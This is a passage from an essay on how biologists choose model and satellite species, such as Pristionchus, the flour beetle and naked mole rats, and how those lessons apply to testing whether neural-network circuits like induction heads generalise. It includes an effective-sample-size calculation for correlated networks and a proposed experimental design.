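The biologist Ralf Sommer complained in 2005 that every established model organism is just one of many species in its group. His remedy was to study similar species alongside it. In *The nematode Pristionchus pacificus as a model system in evolutionary biology*, Sommer (2004) calls this roundworm a "satellite organism", a species that biologists develop for laboratory study so they can compare it with an established model organism, here *C. elegans*.

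A biologist collected *Pristionchus* from garden soil in Pasadena, California, in 1988. According to WormBook, the worm is one millimetre long, can fertilize itself and completes its life cycle in four days. WormAtlas' *Introduction to Pristionchus pacificus Anatomy* notes that many of the tools biologists developed for *C. elegans* also work on it.

Because the two worms are so alike, their differences stand out. Both make the vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, from the same three skin cells. In *C. elegans*, a single gonad cell triggers this with a signal related to a human growth factor. In *Pristionchus*, several gonad cells trigger it over a longer period, and Sommer's group found in 2008 that they use signals from a different family, called Wnt. A biologist who knew only *C. elegans* could easily have thought that the signal it uses was essential for making a vulva.

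*Pristionchus* also helps with Bolker's worry that laboratory species hide how surroundings affect development. It grows either a narrow mouth with one tooth or a wide mouth with two, and worms with the wide mouth can eat other worms. Starvation and crowding make the wide mouth more common. *C. elegans* has no teeth, so biologists could not have studied this effect in it.

Studying a close relative is a good way to find out which features can vary, but it is less useful for finding out which are ancient, because the two species may share a feature that their recent ancestor had only just acquired.

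### What a beetle screen found that fly researchers had missed

The red flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* is a more distant satellite species of the fruit fly, whose lineage separated from the beetle's around 370 million years ago. Klingler and Bucher (2022), in *The red flour beetle T. castaneum*, rank it second only to the fly among insects for studying what genes do. One reason is that biologists can switch off almost any of its genes by injecting matching double-stranded RNA, which makes cells destroy the gene's messenger RNA.

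Biologists first used the beetle to test genes that they already knew from flies. That method exaggerates how much the two species have in common, because it can show that a fly gene does nothing in the beetle but misses beetle genes that nobody thought to test. Hakeemi, Ansari and colleagues (2022), in *Screens in fly and beetle reveal vastly divergent gene sets*, therefore tested about half of the beetle's genes, whether or not anyone expected them to matter. They injected ten female pupae for each gene and examined the animals and their offspring. They compared the results with what biologists knew about four processes in flies: the development of the head, muscles and eggs, and the formation of the back and belly.

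| Where biologists had found that a gene was needed | Genes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fly and beetle | 109 | 52% |
| Beetle only | 76 | 37% |
| Fly only | 23 | 11% |

The figure in the first row is too high. Of the 132 genes known from flies, the team could check only 87 in the beetle. Of these, 64 had a similar role and 23 did not. To be cautious, the team counted the other 45 as shared. If those 45 had split in the same proportion as the 87, the shared part would fall to about 47%.

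Some of the differences may come from the methods rather than the animals. In an earlier part of the screen, the team found 34 genes whose loss caused blisters on the beetle's wings, and 14 of them had no related entry in the fly database. When researchers tested seven of the blister genes in flies, four had a related effect. Follow-up work on muscle genes, however, mostly confirmed that the species differ. For example, removing the gene *nostrin* has no effect on a fly's muscles unless a related gene is also damaged, whereas the beetle needs *nostrin*. The fly seems to have a backup, much as GPT-2 small has backup name movers.

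*In the Spotlight* (Bucher, 2025) mentions two genes whose loss gives beetle larvae a second abdomen in place of a head. Flies don't need either gene to form a head, so nobody would have found them by working from a list of genes known to do that job in flies. Circuit researchers face the same problem if they search a new network only for the kinds of attention head they know from GPT-2 small. They can find out which of those heads are missing, but not what the new network uses instead.

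### Distant branches of the tree

Bolker recommended sampling more widely across the tree of life. If a feature appears in branches that split long ago, it is probably ancient, unless the branches evolved it independently.

In *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo* (2007), Ronald Jenner and Matthew Wills objected to choosing new species for "evo-devo", the study of how development evolves, just to fill gaps in the evolutionary tree. They granted that the usual sample was narrow. There are at least 35 phyla (major groups) of animals, yet four of the field's six main species belong to a single phylum, as Wills pointed out in *Biologists call for better choice of model organisms in 'evo-devo'* (2007). But Jenner and Wills argued that a species chosen to fill a gap would shed light on an important question only by luck. They advised biologists to start from a neglected question, such as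 how insects evolved wings, and choose several species that bear on it.

The best way to choose species depends on what biologists want to know. Jenner and Wills's advice to choose species that illustrate a theme suits someone who wants to explain how wings evolved. It would bring back the old bias if the aim were to estimate how common a feature is, because species chosen this way are likely to be unusual with respect to the theme. Wide sampling is better for such estimates.

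Jenner and Wills also warned against "basal bias", the habit of assuming that a species from an early branch closely resembles the ancestor. A lineage that split off early has had just as long to change as the others. They suggested measuring how much a species' genes have changed before choosing it to represent an ancestor.

Choosing a species because it is closely related to the target species can mislead in a similar way. *Reflections on the past, present and future of developmental biology* gives the example of the primitive streak, a groove that marks the future midline of an early embryo. Rodents form it differently from birds and other mammals, so on this point a chick may be a better guide to humans than a mouse.

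Arcadia Science's *Leveraging evolution to identify novel organismal models of human biology* (2024) compared proteins from 63 species with human ones. A sea anemone had members of 5,663 human gene families, while the sea lamprey had only 4,618 despite being a vertebrate. Some of the lamprey's missing families may be absent only from the published data. Arcadia Science recommends choosing a species for each question, with a distant, convenient one if the relevant genes are ancient and a close relative if they are recent. It has tried the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* as a model for a form of male infertility, since some genes that affect human sperm have counterparts in the alga. A small drug experiment supported the choice for two of those genes.

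### Extreme and resistant species

Krogh's principle often leads biologists to species with extreme traits. *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions* (Gallant, 2025) describes how diabetes researchers studied the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar stable through long fasts. They found a substance in it, exendin-4, that doctors now use to treat type 2 diabetes.

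A species that resists a disease can show what the disease requires. Chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely develop AIDS, so infection alone can't be enough to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such species "negative models" and notes the objection that an animal's resistance may come from a mechanism that humans don't have.

Researchers can test for that by moving the mechanism into another species. Naked mole rats seldom get cancer. In 2013 Vera Gorbunova, Andrei Seluanov and colleagues reported that the animals' cells release an unusually large form of hyaluronan, a gel-like substance between cells, and that the cells were easier to turn cancerous without it. Ten years later they put the mole rat's gene for making this hyaluronan into mice, and the mice developed fewer tumours. The mole rat is not a representative mammal, but studying it gave the team a hypothesis they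 could test in a more typical one.

Biologists might never have looked for this in the animals they usually study. *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* quotes an estimate that mice and rats make up about 85% of the vertebrates used in experiments.

### What happened in practice

Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, counted the species in the journal *Genetics* from 1960 onwards. According to *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, the share of articles on model organisms rose from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to 75% from 1990. In 2010 other species accounted for 25% of the articles but 75% of the species diversity. The average article on one of these species therefore added nine times as much diversity as the average article on a model organism, which is unsurprising because another paper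 on yeast adds no new species.

In biomedical research as a whole, by contrast, the main model organisms' share of publications fell between the 1980s and the 2010s. *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research*, which reported this decline, also found that the range of species had grown substantially since 1975, though NIH-funded work may be considerably less diverse. Peirson (2017), in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science*, adds that the growth slowed in the 1990s, possibly because of changes in funding.

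Particular fields can still narrow the range of species they study. *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms* looked at US National Science Foundation awards for neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. The share that went to genetic model organisms rose from 17% in 1997 to almost 28% in 2017, because awards for other species fell while the number for genetic model organisms stayed about the same.

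None of these counts shows whether biologists' conclusions became more general. If thirty laboratories each study a different species and ask a different question, the literature is diverse, but every finding still rests on one species.

### The case for staying with a few

Adding a species takes a lot of work. Before biologists could readily locate a mutated gene in *Pristionchus*, they had to collect tens of thousands of DNA fragments, develop 577 genetic markers and place 512 of them on a map of its six chromosomes. They could have put that effort into studying *C. elegans*, for which others had already done this groundwork.

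Knowledge of one species also accumulates. Ankeny and Leonelli describe model organisms as a common platform for different branches of biology and a reference point for comparing species. Sommer's group could see that *Pristionchus* uses a different signal to make its vulva because other biologists had spent years working out the signal in *C. elegans*. The two worms have similar vulvas, so a shallow study of both would have missed the difference.

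So the argument for studying a few species in depth also partly supports adding satellite species, because researchers can borrow tools and knowledge from a well-studied relative. Sommer has argued that evo-devo needs a limited number of standardized species with sophisticated tools. Bolker's *Model species in evo-devo* (2014) likewise treats standard and newer species as complementary. Gallant would make species easier to add by funding software that works with any species and research centres that can house unfamiliar animals.

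### Why eight networks can count as one

Adding cases helps less if the cases are related. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), the biologist Joseph Felsenstein imagined 40 species that fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Suppose the species in one group all inherited large bodies and large brains from their common ancestor, while those in the other all have small bodies and small brains. A graph of the 40 species would show a strong link between body size and brain size, even if the two traits varied independently within each group. The pattern comes from a single evolutionary split, so the 40 points give hardly more evidence than two.

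Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences between neighbouring branches of the tree, because those differences reflect changes since the branches separated. Arcadia Science used a related method on its proteins, adjusting each measurement for how long the species had been a single lineage.

A simpler approximation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose researchers give a circuit a score in each of *n* networks, for example the accuracy that a network loses when they ablate its induction heads. If each score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

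σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of n_eff independent scores would have variance σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight networks with a correlation of 0.8 between them have an effective sample size of 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.8) = 8 / 6.6, so they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent networks.

| Networks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 |
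|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

As *n* grows, the effective sample size n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so if the correlation ρ between networks is 0.8, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent networks. Three networks with a correlation of 0.2 give a larger effective sample size than a hundred with a correlation of 0.8.

Researchers can estimate ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between families, if they have several networks from each of several families. If the variance between families is 4 and the variance within them is 1, ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. Eight networks from one family then count as about 1.2 independent networks, while two from each of four unrelated families count as about 4.4.

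The right value of ρ also depends on the scope of the claim. Eight seeds of Pythia-160M are eight independent draws if the claim is only about retrained copies of that model. If the claim is about all transformers, the eight are correlated because they share a design and training data, so an experiment that strongly supports the narrow claim may only weakly support the broad one.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that every pair of networks is equally related, but two Pythia seeds are more alike than a Pythia and a Qwen model. Nobody has established a general value of ρ for circuits, and the value probably differs between induction and more complex tasks.

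### A design for testing a circuit

Networks can differ in seed, size, data, architecture and training stage. Each comparison answers a different question.

| What differs | What the comparison can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | How much a circuit varies by chance | One training run per copy, unless the developer has released several |
| Data | Whether the circuit depends on a particular kind of text | A second body of text and new training runs |
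| Architecture | Whether the circuit depends on parts such as attention heads | New training runs, and new methods for finding corresponding parts |
| Size | Whether a finding in small networks holds in larger ones | Little for released models, but training and analysis cost more as networks grow |
| Training stage | When the circuit forms and whether it lasts | Only analysis, if the developer has saved checkpoints |

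Researchers should first compare networks trained from different random seeds, as a baseline for the other comparisons. Checkpoints are easier to obtain, but all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run belong to one network and add almost nothing to the effective sample. They are mainly useful for checking that a circuit has finished forming before comparing it with another.

Researchers should usually vary the training data next, because so many existing comparisons used networks trained on the same text. Architecture can follow, and size should come earlier if the claim is about large models.

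It is better to vary data and architecture together than one after the other. Suppose researchers train two designs on two bodies of text and measure how many points of accuracy each network loses without its induction heads. These figures are invented:

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 60 | 58 |
| Design 2 | 61 | 12 |

A team that started from Design 1 and Text A would see almost no difference after changing only the text or only the design. It would conclude that neither matters and miss the one combination in which the network hardly uses these heads.

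With three seeds for each combination, the experiment needs twelve networks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a network the size of GPT-2 small and 10 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have normally formed, that is about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about five hours for each network and two and a half days for all twelve. For a single network with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the same processor would need nearly five years. The full design is therefore practical only for small networks, and researchers have to rely on released models for larger ones.

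Researchers can also build the equivalent of a resistant species, a network that should not develop the circuit. If induction heads form because ordinary text repeats itself, a network trained on text without repeated phrases should not develop them. If it does, repetition is not necessary. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind ran a similar experiment with sequences of images. Their transformers learned to use earlier examples in a sequence when the training data had certain properties, such as items of the same kind appearing in clusters.

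The last step is to test the finding on released models from developers who share as little as possible. These models differ in many ways at once, so researchers won't be able to tell what caused a mismatch. But agreement among them is better evidence for a broad claim than agreement among more random seeds of the same model. Researchers should decide beforehand what would count as the same circuit, and search each new network without a list of expected heads, as the beetle team did with genes.

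### What is easier with networks, and what is harder

Circuit researchers can copy a network exactly, read all of its weights, and rerun its training with one thing changed. Biologists can't rerun the separation of flies and beetles, and they come closest to this kind of experiment with fast-breeding microbes. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor to see whether they would evolve alike.

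Circuit researchers can also create unrelated cases by retraining networks. They can choose each network's seed, training text and design, so they know exactly what any two networks have in common. Biologists have to accept the family tree as it is and correct for shared ancestry afterwards.

That advantage disappears with models that companies have trained. Two models with different names may be close relatives without outsiders knowing, so researchers can't work out how many independent cases they have. Models with closed weights, which may include the ones most people use, will be missing from the sample.

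Networks also go out of date, while biologists can still use what Morgan learned about fruit flies. Researchers could keep a fixed set of open networks as a reference and run the same tests on each important new release. This would show which circuits persist as models change, though only for models whose weights researchers can get.
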